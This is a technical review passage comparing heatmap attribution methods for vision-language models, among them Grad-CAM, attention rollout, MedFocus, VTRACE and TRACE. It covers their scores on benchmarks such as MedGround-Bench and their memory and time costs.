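The size of the fused heatmap's lead probably depends on training. On test A, it led by 17 points here but by only 6 in the results from Li and colleagues. The extra training on phrases seems to have helped the encoder heatmap much more than the fused one, although the two groups may also have scored the boxes differently.

Scores also depend on how a heatmap's values are used to choose a box. Adding up the values inside each box favours large boxes, while dividing that sum by the box's area favours tiny boxes around the brightest spot. Subramanian and colleagues divided by the square root of the area, after tuning the exponent on RefCOCOg. With CLIP as the model, Grad-CAM then scored 56.92% on the people in test A, against 50.10% for their full method, ReCLIP, which combines isolated boxes with rules for words such as "left". When they discarded all boxes smaller than 5% of the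 image, Grad-CAM scored 59.66% and ReCLIP 60.47%, so Grad-CAM lost its lead on people even though its heatmaps were the same.

The model itself can also cause a wrong box. Subramanian and colleagues gave CLIP computer-generated scenes, each with two captions that differed in one word, such as "A blue sphere to the left of a red cylinder" and the same caption with "right". Six versions of CLIP chose the correct caption between 43% and 53% of the time, about the same as guessing. When the captions differed in the objects they listed, accuracy was between 90% and 96%. ALBEF's results were similar. For "the dog on the left", a heatmap that highlights both dogs scores lower on localization, but it may accurately explain a model that largely ignores "left".

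### Removing inputs from LXMERT

Chefer and colleagues tested how heatmaps relate to a model's answers rather than to boxes drawn by people. They removed image regions or question words from LXMERT's input in order of importance and recorded how its accuracy changed over 10,000 questions. Their propagation rules, which trace attention and gradients through all the layers, did better than the earlier methods they tested. Cui and colleagues repeated the test in May 2026 with simpler rules, though they say the results don't fully reflect the advantage they claim.

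This is better evidence of faithfulness than ranking boxes, but it comes from an older kind of model. LXMERT gets its image features from a separate object detector, so each image token represents a detected object or region rather than a patch. These regions can overlap. Removing the token for a dog may leave most of the dog in the token for "dog on a sofa", and a correct heatmap would then score lower than it should.

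The detector also limits what the test can compare. Grad-CAM applied to LXMERT's own cross-attention is a form of fused-layer attribution, so its results don't measure how well Grad-CAM works on a vision encoder.

### MedGround-Bench

MedGround-Bench, which Xiong and colleagues released in May 2026, is the largest of these comparisons on recent large vision-language models. It contains chest X-rays on which experts have marked regions. Xiong and colleagues used three datasets (ImaGenome, VinDR-CXR and PadChest-GR) to write 6,170 questions of the form "Is there evidence of [attribute] in the image?", where the attribute is a disease or another finding. They tested six models on these questions, two each from the Qwen2.5-VL, Gemma 3 and MedGemma families.

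For each model, they kept a question only if it passed several checks:

1. The model answered correctly.
2. The answer flipped when an image editor removed the finding from the marked region.
3. The answer stayed the same after two edits outside that region, one aimed at the finding and one at any abnormality.

The first two checks establish that the marked region was necessary for the answer, which most localization tests, including RefCOCO+, do not measure. The last check excludes models that change their answer whenever the picture changes.

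In the direct mode, where the models answer "yes" or "no" immediately, only 1,880 of about 37,000 combinations of model and question (5%) remained. In the reasoning mode, where they write out steps first, 2,060 remained. The share ranged from 1.4% for a small Qwen model on VinDR-CXR to 20% for MedGemma 1.5 on ImaGenome.

The questions may partly explain the low share. Each one names a finding that is present, so the correct answer always appears to be "yes". Gemma3-4B answered 85% of the ImaGenome questions correctly in the direct mode, but only 3% passed all the checks. A model that answers "yes" too readily would produce this pattern, because it would often be right without depending on the marked region.

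In the surviving cases, therefore, one known region decides the answer. The two versions of MedGemma, which has medical training, supply 55% of the direct cases, so specialised models are overrepresented. A method's score on these cases may not apply to answers that depend on several weak cues or hardly depend on the image.

Xiong and colleagues ran 11 existing methods on these cases. They turned each heatmap into boxes by keeping the top tenth of its non-zero values and drawing a box around each connected area. The table gives the direct-mode results for the methods most relevant here and for MedFocus, the team's own method. Overlap is IoU, and all values are percentages.

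| Method | ImaGenome: overlap | ImaGenome: precision | ImaGenome: recall | VinDR-CXR: overlap | PadChest-GR: overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single attention head | 15.87 | 48.17 | 19.12 | 6.93 | 14.33 |
| Attention rollout | 2.70 | 12.70 | 3.30 | 0.70 | 2.77 |
| Grad-CAM | 34.47 | 44.81 | 80.62 | 8.53 | 20.33 |
| Gradient-weighted attention | 39.24 | 39.25 | 99.90 | 7.73 | 22.73 |
| Occlusion | 22.16 | 60.25 | 36.72 | 13.62 | 20.56 |
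| MedFocus | 54.28 | 64.65 | 80.06 | 14.86 | 33.02 |

Occlusion covers one small square of the image at a time and records how the output changes. The other methods were layer-wise relevance propagation, Grad-CAM++, integrated gradients, RISE and two procedures that prompt the model to identify the relevant region.

### Broad boxes and high scores

On ImaGenome, gradient-weighted attention has the highest overlap of the 11 methods, but its recall and precision are those of a box around nearly the whole X-ray. The pattern is the same on VinDR-CXR and PadChest-GR, where its recall is 100% and its precision equals its overlap. Judging from these numbers, the marked regions fill roughly 39% of the image on ImaGenome, 8% on VinDR-CXR and 23% on PadChest-GR.

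Oddly, a threshold meant to keep a tenth of the values regularly produced a box around the whole image. The heatmaps may have been nearly flat, with many tied values, or thin connected streaks may have run across the image and stretched the box to its edges. Either way, the result is weak evidence of whether multiplying attention by gradients ranks the patches correctly.

The region sizes also imply that a small box placed at random on ImaGenome would have an average precision of about 39%. Grad-CAM is only slightly better at 44.81%, and the single attention head reaches 48.17%. The attention head also leads on PadChest-GR, with 31.42% to Grad-CAM's 26.01%, while Grad-CAM leads narrowly on VinDR-CXR, with 11.95% to 11.09%. Grad-CAM's large lead in overlap therefore comes mainly from highlighting more of the image. Occlusion's precision is far above chance on both ImaGenome (60.25%) and VinDR-CXR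 (22.13%), although Grad-CAM has higher overlap on ImaGenome.

Rollout is much worse than chance. Its precision is 12.70%, so its boxes must mostly lie outside the marked regions, unless many of its heatmaps produced no usable box. If Xiong and colleagues computed rollout in the language model, its bias towards early tokens would have this effect, because the first patches lie along the top edge of an X-ray, above most of the lungs.

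Tuning the threshold removes much of the apparent difference between methods. Xiong and colleagues used held-out questions to choose a separate threshold for each model and for three of the methods. The values below are averages over all the direct cases.

| Method | Overlap, fixed threshold | Overlap, tuned threshold | Recall, fixed threshold | Recall, tuned threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single attention head | 14.01 | 25.29 | 22.56 | 70.18 |
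| Integrated gradients | 13.24 | 26.40 | 21.62 | 75.53 |
| Occlusion | 20.41 | 25.84 | 41.42 | 67.12 |

After tuning, all three methods score between 25% and 27%, about as well as a box around the whole image. Gradient-weighted attention averages 26.3% over the same cases. Tuning for overlap mostly made the boxes larger, and precision fell for every method in the table. Untuned Grad-CAM averages 23.7%, slightly below the tuned attention head. The ranking of Grad-CAM above attention in the main results therefore doesn't hold under a fairer choice of threshold, although tuning Grad-CAM as well could restore it.

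Grad-CAM's main result of 34.47% is also less certain than its two decimal places suggest. In a breakdown by body region, its average overlap is 29.04% for the 767 ImaGenome cases that involve the lungs. Even if it had scored 100% on the other 37 cases, its average over all 804 would be only 32.3%. The two figures must therefore come from different heatmaps, possibly because Xiong and colleagues recomputed some for the threshold comparison. The difference is large enough to affect the ranking, since at about 29% Grad-CAM would fall below Grad-CAM++, a variant that weights the gradients differently and scored 30.54% on ImaGenome.

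The model matters at least as much. Xiong and colleagues separately tested Lingshu-7B, a medical version of Qwen2.5-VL, and Grad-CAM's overlap on ImaGenome was only 8.87%, with a recall of 11.04%. Its precision was 42.19%, close to its average on the other six models. Grad-CAM's boxes on Lingshu-7B were small and missed most of the marked region, whereas its boxes on the other models covered most of it, but neither result shows that Grad-CAM had found the evidence.

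### Which layer the Grad-CAM row describes

Xiong and colleagues describe their Grad-CAM as gradient-weighted activations of "hidden states" and say they chose each model's best layer using held-out questions. They don't specify whether those layers belong to the vision encoder or the language model. If they belong to the vision encoder, the Grad-CAM row is vision-encoder Grad-CAM, and the benchmark covers all three kinds of method. If they belong to the language model, Grad-CAM and gradient-weighted attention are both fused-layer methods, and the benchmark doesn't include vision-encoder Grad-CAM.

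The reasoning mode comes closer to a controlled comparison because every method that needs a target uses the same one, the probability of the whole generated text. Many existing methods did worse in this mode. Grad-CAM++, for example, fell from 30.54% to 23.70% on ImaGenome. A likely cause is that many words in a long answer depend on the question or the previous words, not on the finding. But the retained cases also differ between the two modes, so the fall can't be attributed only to the longer answers.

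### MedFocus

MedFocus uses neither gradients nor attention weights. It starts with 11 named parts of the chest, such as the left lung and the outline of the heart, and finds them in each X-ray by matching it to a normal one on which their positions are known. A segmentation model then refines the boundaries. MedFocus covers one part at a time with a black box and measures how much less likely the model's original answer becomes. For part $c$ and an answer with words $y_1,\dots,y_T$, it computes

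$$\Delta_c=\sum_{t=1}^{T}\max\bigl(0,\ \log p(y_t\mid x,q,y_{<t})-\log p(y_t\mid \tilde x_c,q,y_{<t})\bigr),$$

where $x$ is the original image, $\tilde x_c$ is the image with part $c$ covered, and $q$ is the question. The part with the largest $\Delta_c$ becomes the explanation. MedFocus also tries four pairs, such as both lungs together, because covering one lung may change little if the other contains the same evidence.

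Suppose the model answers "yes" with a probability of 0.9. Covering the heart lowers this to 0.3, and covering the left lung lowers it to 0.8. Then $\Delta$ is $\log(0.9/0.3)\approx 1.10$ for the heart and $\log(0.9/0.8)\approx 0.12$ for the lung, so MedFocus selects the heart. If covering each part in turn never lowers the probability by more than a quarter, MedFocus returns the whole image.

MedFocus measures what happens when evidence is removed, so it has a more direct claim to faithfulness than the other methods in the table, except occlusion. Its overlap averaged 37.93% over the direct cases, compared with about 26% for the tuned methods. It also found evidence in both lungs more often. When experts had marked both, MedFocus covered at least a quarter of each in 87.8% of cases, compared with 57.6% for Grad-CAM and 5.7% for the attention head.

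However, MedFocus's lead on ImaGenome comes in large part from its choice of candidates. The 11 parts are taken from ImaGenome's list of anatomical regions, which experts used to mark the findings in that dataset. MedFocus therefore chooses from a short list that closely matches the possible right answers, while occlusion and Grad-CAM have to find the outline without a list. The lungs appear in 95% of the retained ImaGenome cases, so a fixed box around both lungs would be a useful baseline.

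VinDR-CXR is a harder test because its marked regions are much smaller. MedFocus scored higher than occlusion on overlap (14.86% against 13.62%) but lower on precision (16.00% against 22.13%). When the finding is a small nodule, MedFocus can at best identify the lung that contains it. A list with finer anatomical parts could fix this, but the results don't yet show that covering anatomical parts works better than covering small squares when the evidence is small.

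Xiong and colleagues also tried replacing the black box with a realistic edit that paints healthy tissue over the part. Average overlap with the experts' boxes fell from 37.93% to 32.27%. A realistic edit may leave some of the disease in place or change the answer less. The lower overlap doesn't mean black boxes are more faithful in general, because overlap doesn't measure how well either intervention reflects the model's use of the image.

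### Ranking image and text together

In every test except the one on LXMERT, the heatmaps cover only the image. When a model answers a question about a diagram, a user may also want to know whether the answer depended more on the diagram or on the wording, which requires ranking patches and words on one scale. *Tracing the Evidence* (Yuan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found that existing methods tend to rank visual evidence too low when they rank patches and words together.

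In one example from September 2026, a model correctly counted two dogs in a picture, but two of the methods that Yuan and colleagues tested ranked no image patch among the top ten tokens. Option letters, punctuation and words from the question took up much of the list. This ranking could still be correct, since an image has far more tokens than a short question and each patch may contribute only a little. The option letters could also matter more to the wording of the answer than any one patch does. Whether the ranking is correct depends on how removing the tokens changes the model's output.

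Yuan and colleagues propose VTRACE, which uses the attention weights and value vectors in the language model's layers but no gradients. It first subtracts from each token's value vector the average for that token's input type, image or text, so that only what distinguishes a token from others of its type counts. It then measures how strongly each token moves each later token's vector in the direction of the total change made by attention. The results form a matrix $\widehat W$ of direct contributions.

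VTRACE then adds up the indirect routes. If $\gamma$ sets the weight given to longer routes, the total contribution is

$$R=\gamma\widehat W+\gamma^2\widehat W^2+\gamma^3\widehat W^3+\cdots=(I-\gamma\widehat W)^{-1}-I .$$

The sum has a finite number of terms because tokens can contribute only to later ones. With $\gamma = 1$, suppose a patch contributes 0.2 to each of four words in the model's reasoning, and each of these words contributes 0.3 to the answer. The four routes add up to 4 × 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.24, even if the patch contributes almost nothing to the answer directly. In a picture of a police officer, the cap ranked 164th of 176 patches when Yuan and colleagues counted only direct contributions, 51st when they followed the single strongest route, and 2nd when they added up all the routes.

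The last step rescales the image scores. VTRACE removes all the image tokens, then all the text tokens, then both, and measures how far the log-probability of the response falls each time. It divides the joint effect between image and text using Shapley values. Suppose the log-probability falls by 2 without the image, 3 without the text and 4 without either. The image's share is then $\tfrac12(2+4-3)=1.5$ and the text's is $\tfrac12(3+4-2)=2.5$, so the image should account for 37.5% of the total. If the patches' scores add up to 0.1 and the words' scores to 0.9, VTRACE multiplies every patch's score by 5.4 to reach that proportion. This doesn't change how the patches rank against each other.

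Yuan and colleagues compared VTRACE with seven other methods on six sets of visual reasoning questions. They held each model's original response fixed and measured the response's average probability per token as they removed or restored input tokens. The results below are for Qwen3-VL-8B on MMStar, a set of multiple-choice questions about images. In the joint test, the ranking includes text tokens as well as image patches.

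| Method | Image only: insertion | Image only: deletion | Joint: insertion | Joint: deletion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention rollout | 0.539 | 0.439 | 0.501 | 0.273 |
| AttnLRP | 0.563 | 0.384 | 0.529 | 0.219 |
| FlashTrace | 0.555 | 0.394 | 0.554 | 0.204 |
| VTRACE | 0.600 | 0.352 | 0.581 | 0.180 |

FlashTrace follows contributions through the model's written reasoning for a limited number of steps. VTRACE did best on all four measures. Yuan and colleagues report that VTRACE improved the joint insertion score by 7.1% and the joint deletion score by 18.0% across the six sets.

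The joint results may favor VTRACE, because its rescaling step removes tokens and measures the probability of the response, much as the test does when scoring it. The other methods had no such step. VTRACE also leads in the image-only results, which are fairer in this respect because rescaling can't change the order of the patches. These results support the claim that following more routes, or subtracting the average vector, improves the ranking of patches, but they don't separate the effects of the two.

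Rollout did much better here than on MedGround-Bench. In the image-only test, its insertion score is 0.100 above its deletion score. A random order would score about the same on both if the tests cover the whole ranking, so rollout's order probably contains some information about what the model uses. The two studies used different models, images and questions, and they also measured different things. Yuan and colleagues removed patch tokens, which may hold information from elsewhere in the picture, whereas MedGround-Bench compares locations. Rollout's failure on location is more serious for a user looking at a heatmap drawn over a photograph.

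### The missing three-way test

None of these studies clearly tests vision-encoder Grad-CAM, attention-based attribution and fused-layer attribution on one model with the same target score. The ALBEF comparisons change both the target and the layer, and they don't include raw attention. Yuan and colleagues tested seven methods, including rollout but not Grad-CAM. MedGround-Bench may do so in its reasoning mode, but only if its Grad-CAM uses the vision encoder.

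ALBEF would allow a clean version of the test. The gradient of $s_{\text{itm}}$ flows through the fused layers into the image encoder, so the same score can produce a Grad-CAM heatmap from the encoder's activations and a gradient-weighted heatmap from the cross-attention. Raw cross-attention is computed without a target, but a deletion test can still use $s_{\text{itm}}$ to evaluate it. Because the methods take their values from different depths, the test would need to choose each method's layer with equal care and cover pixels instead of removing tokens.

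## What each method costs to build and run

All three methods need a copy of the model whose internal values the user can read. Each uses different values, which affects how much code, memory and time it needs.

### Access to the model

The table includes masking methods such as RISE for comparison.

| Method | Activations | Attention weights | Gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vision-encoder Grad-CAM | One layer of the vision encoder | None | From the target score back to that layer |
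| Raw or relative attention | None | One row per head | None |
| Attention rollout | None | Full matrices from every layer | None |
| Chefer's rules, GLIMPSE | None | Full matrices from the layers used | For each of those weights |
| Token Activation Map | Last layer of the language model | None | None |
| Masking | None | None | None |

Masking is the only method that works through a commercial interface that takes an image and returns text. If the service also returns token probabilities, the user can ask what color a dog is, cover a region of the image, repeat the question and see how far the probability of "brown" falls. But services often report only the few most likely tokens, so "brown" may drop off the list once the dog is covered. Longer answers are harder to test because the user has to supply the original answer and get its probability back, which many services don't allow.

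If the service returns only text, the user can repeat each call and measure the share of answers that say "brown", provided the service samples its answers at random. For a true probability $p$ and $m$ calls, the standard error of that share is $\sqrt{p(1-p)/m}$. With 20 calls it is at most 0.11, which is small enough to detect a fall from 0.9 to 0.3 but not one from 0.9 to 0.8. Testing 16 regions this way takes 340 calls, including 20 for the original image.

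Asking the model to draw a box around its evidence takes only one call, but the box may have little to do with the answer. When Xiong and colleagues tried this on open models, the boxes had a precision of 15% on ImaGenome, well below what small random boxes would get. A heatmap computed on an open model can also be applied to the commercial one, but it explains the open model, so it is only a guess about which region to cover first when testing the commercial one.

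### Building vision-encoder Grad-CAM

The code first generates the answer as usual. It then runs the model again on the image, question and answer with gradient recording on, while a hook copies the chosen layer's activations. A backward pass from the target score computes the gradients for the Grad-CAM formula.

The second run is necessary because text-generation functions normally switch gradient recording off to save memory. Some models' code also switches it off inside the vision encoder, particularly if the developers never trained that part. The backward pass then ends at the language model's input, so the encoder's activations get no gradient.

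A frequent mistake is to follow instructions written for convolutional networks and use the last convolutional layer. A vision transformer usually contains only one convolution, the patch-embedding layer at the very start, where programmers tend to implement the multiplication of each square's colour values as a convolution. Code that searches for the last convolution finds this layer and raises no error. The heatmap has the right number of cells, but its activations come from before any attention layer and describe only the colours and simple patterns in each square. For vision transformers, the standard recipe in the Grad-CAM library that Nishankar and colleagues used reads the input to the last block instead.

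In a large vision-language model, the hook can also end up on a block whose output never reaches the language model, such as the encoder's last block when the patch tokens come from the block before it. The activations there look normal but have no gradient. A quick test is to set the hooked activations to zero during a run. If the target score stays exactly the same, the hook is in the wrong place.

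An encoder that merges neighbouring patches or computes attention in windows may store patches group by group instead of row by row, in which case a simple reshape scrambles the heatmap. To find the true order, one can change the colours of a single patch in the image and see which vector changes at the patch-embedding layer. Only one should change, because no information has moved between patches yet.

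### Building the attention and fused-layer methods

Raw attention takes less code. The main difficulty is finding the image tokens. The prompt usually contains a single placeholder for the image, which the model replaces with hundreds of tokens, so positions counted in the original prompt are wrong for everything after the placeholder.

Suppose 35 text tokens come before 576 image tokens in a 24 by 24 grid, and the code starts reading at position 0. Each patch's value then appears 35 cells late, which is one row down and 11 columns to the right, wrapping to the next row at the right edge. The first 35 cells show the weights on text, including the start-of-text token. That token is a common attention sink, so the top left corner lights up for every question. Some models also insert extra tokens at the end of each row of patches or use several crops of the image, which shifts the later values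 again.

Checking that there are as many image tokens as cells catches some of these errors. A stricter check is to confirm that the vectors at the supposed image positions in the language model's input are identical to the converted patch tokens from the encoder.

FlashAttention and similar programs compute the attention output in small blocks and never store the full matrix of weights, which attention maps need. Requesting the weights may raise an error, return nothing or switch to slower code, depending on the library and version. The simplest solution is to select the plain version of attention, which many libraries call "eager". Vision-encoder Grad-CAM avoids the problem because it uses activations rather than attention weights.

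A developer can also keep the fast code and recompute only the weights the heatmap needs. A hook saves the query at the answer position and the keys of all tokens, after the model has added position information to them, and the softmax formula gives one row of weights per head. For attention times gradient, the hook also saves the value vectors and the gradient of each head's output, which together give the gradient for each weight.

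Fused-layer attribution with Chefer's rules needs a hook in every layer and a running record across them, so it takes more code than any other method in the table except GLIMPSE. The Token Activation Map needs a hook only in the last layer.

### The memory for attention weights

Consider a language model with 32 layers and 32 heads per layer that receives 1,000 tokens. At two bytes per weight, storing all its attention takes

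$$32 \times 32 \times 1{,}000^2 \times 2 \text{ bytes} \approx 2 \text{ GB}.$$

With 3,000 tokens, the total is nine times as large, about 18 GB. Almost half the attention weights in a causal model are zero, but plain attention code stores them too.

Reading one layer at a time reduces peak memory to 64 MB for 1,000 tokens and 576 MB for 3,000. For rollout, the code averages a layer's heads, multiplies the result into a running product and discards the layer's weights before the next layer runs. The running product takes 2 MB at 1,000 tokens. Raw attention needs less memory than rollout because it uses one row per head, which comes to 2 MB across all 32 layers.

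Backpropagation needs the weights again, so gradient methods usually save only each layer's input and recompute the rest when the backward pass reaches that layer. With 4,096-entry vectors, the saved inputs for 1,000 tokens take about 262 MB, and recomputing the rest adds roughly one forward pass.

For Chefer's rules on a single sequence, this order is convenient. The heatmap is one row of the final record, and the code can compute that row from the last layer to the first. It starts with a row $r$ that has a 1 at the answer position and zeros elsewhere, then applies

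$$r \leftarrow r + r\bar A$$

at each layer as its gradients become available. The full record is never needed. GLIMPSE has to know the size of the gradients in all the layers before it can weight any of them. It can still save memory by storing one combined matrix per layer instead of 32 separate heads, which takes 64 MB in this example.

Many programs also store gradients for the model's parameters, which a heatmap doesn't use. For a model with 7 billion parameters, these gradients take 14 GB at two bytes each. Switching them off doesn't affect the gradients for activations and attention weights.

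Gu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *A Good Initialization Is All You Need for Faithful Visual Attribution*, measured how much memory different methods use with LLaVA-1.5-7B. Their own masking method used 13.4 GB, roughly the size of the model's parameters. LLaVA-CAM, from the Grad-CAM family, used 37.1 GB, or 16.3 GB after they optimised it for memory. IGOS++, which uses gradients to search for a mask, used 93.9 GB before optimisation and 18.9 GB after. The optimisations removed most of the extra memory use but required additional engineering.

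### Measured times

In their August 2026 benchmark, Nishankar and colleagues timed the methods on image classifiers, using one graphics card and 224 × 224 pixel images.

| Method | Milliseconds per heatmap |
|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 26.5 |
| Attention rollout | 41.0 |
| RISE | 669.9 |
| Occlusion | 11,011 |

These figures are for image models only. The timings do not apply to large vision-language models, which add billions of parameters and a much longer backward pass.

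The table doesn't show that rollout is slower than Grad-CAM either, because rollout was timed only on ViT-B/16, one of the largest models in the benchmark, while Grad-CAM's time is an average over eight models. Small differences between the fast methods are also unreliable. SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over several noisy copies of an image, took 20.9 milliseconds, while a single plain gradient took 31.9. The extra copies can't have saved time, so the measurements must include overheads unrelated to the methods. The gap between Grad-CAM and occlusion, a factor of about 415, is too large for these overheads to explain.

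Zhang and colleagues measured times on two large vision-language models with an NVIDIA RTX A6000 graphics card. Their times include using the heatmap to choose a crop, so computing the heatmap alone takes somewhat less time.

| Seconds on the graphics card | LLaVA-1.5 | InstructBLIP |
|---|---|---|
| Generating one answer token | 0.17 | 0.06 |
| Relative attention | 1.16 | 0.28 |
| Attention × gradient | 0.89 | 0.29 |
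| Gradient at the image pixels | 2.36 | 0.60 |

Relative attention took about as long as generating seven tokens with LLaVA-1.5 or five with InstructBLIP. It isn't clearly faster than the gradient version, because it needs a second forward pass for the generic instruction. On LLaVA-1.5 without a graphics card, relative attention took 14.4 seconds and the gradient version took 11.3.

The last row is the closest available guide to the running time of vision-encoder Grad-CAM. The gradient in that row passes through the whole language model and then the whole encoder to reach the pixels. Grad-CAM's gradient takes the same route but stops near the end of the encoder, so about 2.4 seconds is a reasonable ceiling for one heatmap on this model and card.

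### Costs that grow with the answer

All of Zhang and colleagues' methods explain only the first answer token, so the computation they need doesn't depend on the answer's length. Explaining each word separately takes more computation as the answer gets longer. Shen gives no times for GLIMPSE, which needs a backward pass for every generated token. If each token took as long as the attention-times-gradient method did on LLaVA-1.5, explaining a 50-token answer would take about 45 seconds. The actual time for that model should be lower, since a program can reuse one forward pass for all 50 backward passes, but it then has to keep the stored values in memory until the last backward pass finishes.

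If the user wants only one map for the whole answer, Grad-CAM needs just one backward pass from the summed log-probability, because the gradient of a sum is the sum of the gradients. GLIMPSE can't do this without changing its result, because it removes negative values and applies its weights for each token before adding the maps.

Using only the later layers also reduces computation, because the backward pass can stop at the earliest layer used. Shen found that the last 38 layers of Qwen2.5-VL matched human attention about as well as all the layers did (1.011 against 1.014). Vision-encoder Grad-CAM's backward pass cannot stop early, because the gradient must cross every layer of the language model to reach the encoder.

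The Token Activation Map needs no backward pass. Once the model has run, each word's raw map takes one dot product per patch, and the final vectors for 1,000 patches, with 4,096 entries each, take up about 8 MB. The later version by Liang and colleagues runs the model on several sizes of the image, so it needs more compute for each size added.

### The cost of choosing a layer

Choosing a layer takes little computing but may require labelled examples. Xiong and colleagues set aside 144 questions from PadChest-GR for tuning. One run of the model can produce heatmaps for all its layers, so 144 questions take 144 runs, however many layers are compared. Marking the correct regions is the expensive part, especially if it takes a radiologist. Experts had already marked them in PadChest-GR, but a team with a new kind of image would have to pay for the marking, and probably pay again if it later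 changed the task or the model.

Even with 144 examples, the standard error is about 4 percentage points for a layer whose brightest point falls in the correct region half the time, so a 3-point lead over the next layer may be luck. The problem is worse when choosing among single heads, because a model with 32 layers of 32 heads has 1,024 candidates, and some will score well by chance.

Averaging over all the layers avoids the need for labels to choose one. Zhang and colleagues chose layer 14 for LLaVA-1.5 using a small held-out set, then compared it with the average. Averaging raised question-answering accuracy after cropping by 0.28 points for relative attention and 0.20 for attention times gradient. On InstructBLIP, it lowered accuracy by 1.04 and 0.73 points. Their text reports a loss of about 3.5 points for the gradient version, which doesn't match their table. By the table, a team without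 labels would lose little by averaging, at least when using the heatmap to choose crops. Accuracy after cropping doesn't measure faithfulness, which averaging may harm more.

Deletion tests can replace expert labels, but they take computing time. Testing 32 layers on 50 examples, with 20 masked images for each heatmap, takes 32,000 forward passes. At a fifth of a second per pass, this takes just under two hours on one graphics card. The tests are probably cheaper than expert annotation, and they measure faithfulness more directly.

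### The price of checking a heatmap by masking

A basic way to check a highlighted region is to mask it, rerun the model and compare the drop in the target score with the drop from masking other regions of the same size. With ten comparison regions, this takes 12 forward passes: one on the original image, one with the highlighted region masked and one for each comparison region. On an open model, the answer's length hardly affects the compute needed, because one pass gives the probabilities of all the words in the original answer, as Xiong and colleagues note for MedFocus.

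| Procedure | Forward passes |
|---|---|
| Highlighted region and ten others of equal size | 12 |
| MedFocus: 11 body parts, four pairs and the original image | 16 |
| Each cell of a 4 × 4 grid, and the original image | 17 |
| Deletion curves in 20 steps, for the heatmap and one random order | 40 |
| TRACE, with five rounds of 32 masks | up to 160 |
| PhaseWin search over about 64 regions | about 1,500 to 2,200 |
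| Greedy search over about 64 regions | about 4,100 to 4,250 |

On a commercial service that returns probabilities, 12 passes cost about as much as asking one question about each of 12 images, since every masked image is a new input.

The last three procedures in the table search for the important regions without starting from a heatmap. Greedy search tries every region, keeps the one that raises the score most, then tries each remaining region alongside it, and repeats until none are left. For 64 regions, this means testing 64 + 63 + … + 1 = 2,080 combinations. Gu and colleagues count about twice as many passes, which would fit a search that scores each combination both with its regions visible and with them covered. PhaseWin, an earlier shortcut, cuts the number of passes by roughly half or more.

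TRACE, their own method, saves more by not ranking all the regions. The user decides how many regions the explanation may contain, and TRACE samples random sets of that size. It runs the model on only the regions in each set, keeps the sets with the highest target scores and makes their regions more likely to be sampled in the next round. After the last round, it returns the best set found. This took 15.8 seconds per image on Qwen2.5-VL-3B and 22.3 seconds on LLaVA-1.5-7B. LLaVA-CAM took 11.3 and 15.4 seconds in the same comparison, far longer than one Grad-CAM heatmap should need, probably because its procedure tried a series of masks.

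TRACE isn't guaranteed to return the best set. If one set in 200 is nearly optimal, 160 purely random samples have a 55% chance of including such a set. Gu and colleagues estimate that the chance rises to 88% if every round increases the odds of drawing a good set by half, but that rate of improvement is an assumption. Starting a full greedy ranking with TRACE only reduces the number of passes from about 4,150 to 3,980 on one set of questions with Qwen2.5-VL-3B.

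TRACE is most useful as a benchmark when checking an existing heatmap. The tester compares the model's score when only the heatmap's top regions are visible with its score when only a TRACE set of the same size is visible. If the TRACE set scores 0.9 and the heatmap's regions score 0.4, the heatmap has missed a combination that is enough for the answer. Similar scores are weaker evidence, because the TRACE search may also have missed a better set. The 12-pass check is still necessary in either case, because a region can be enough for an answer even if the model didn't rely on it when given the whole image.
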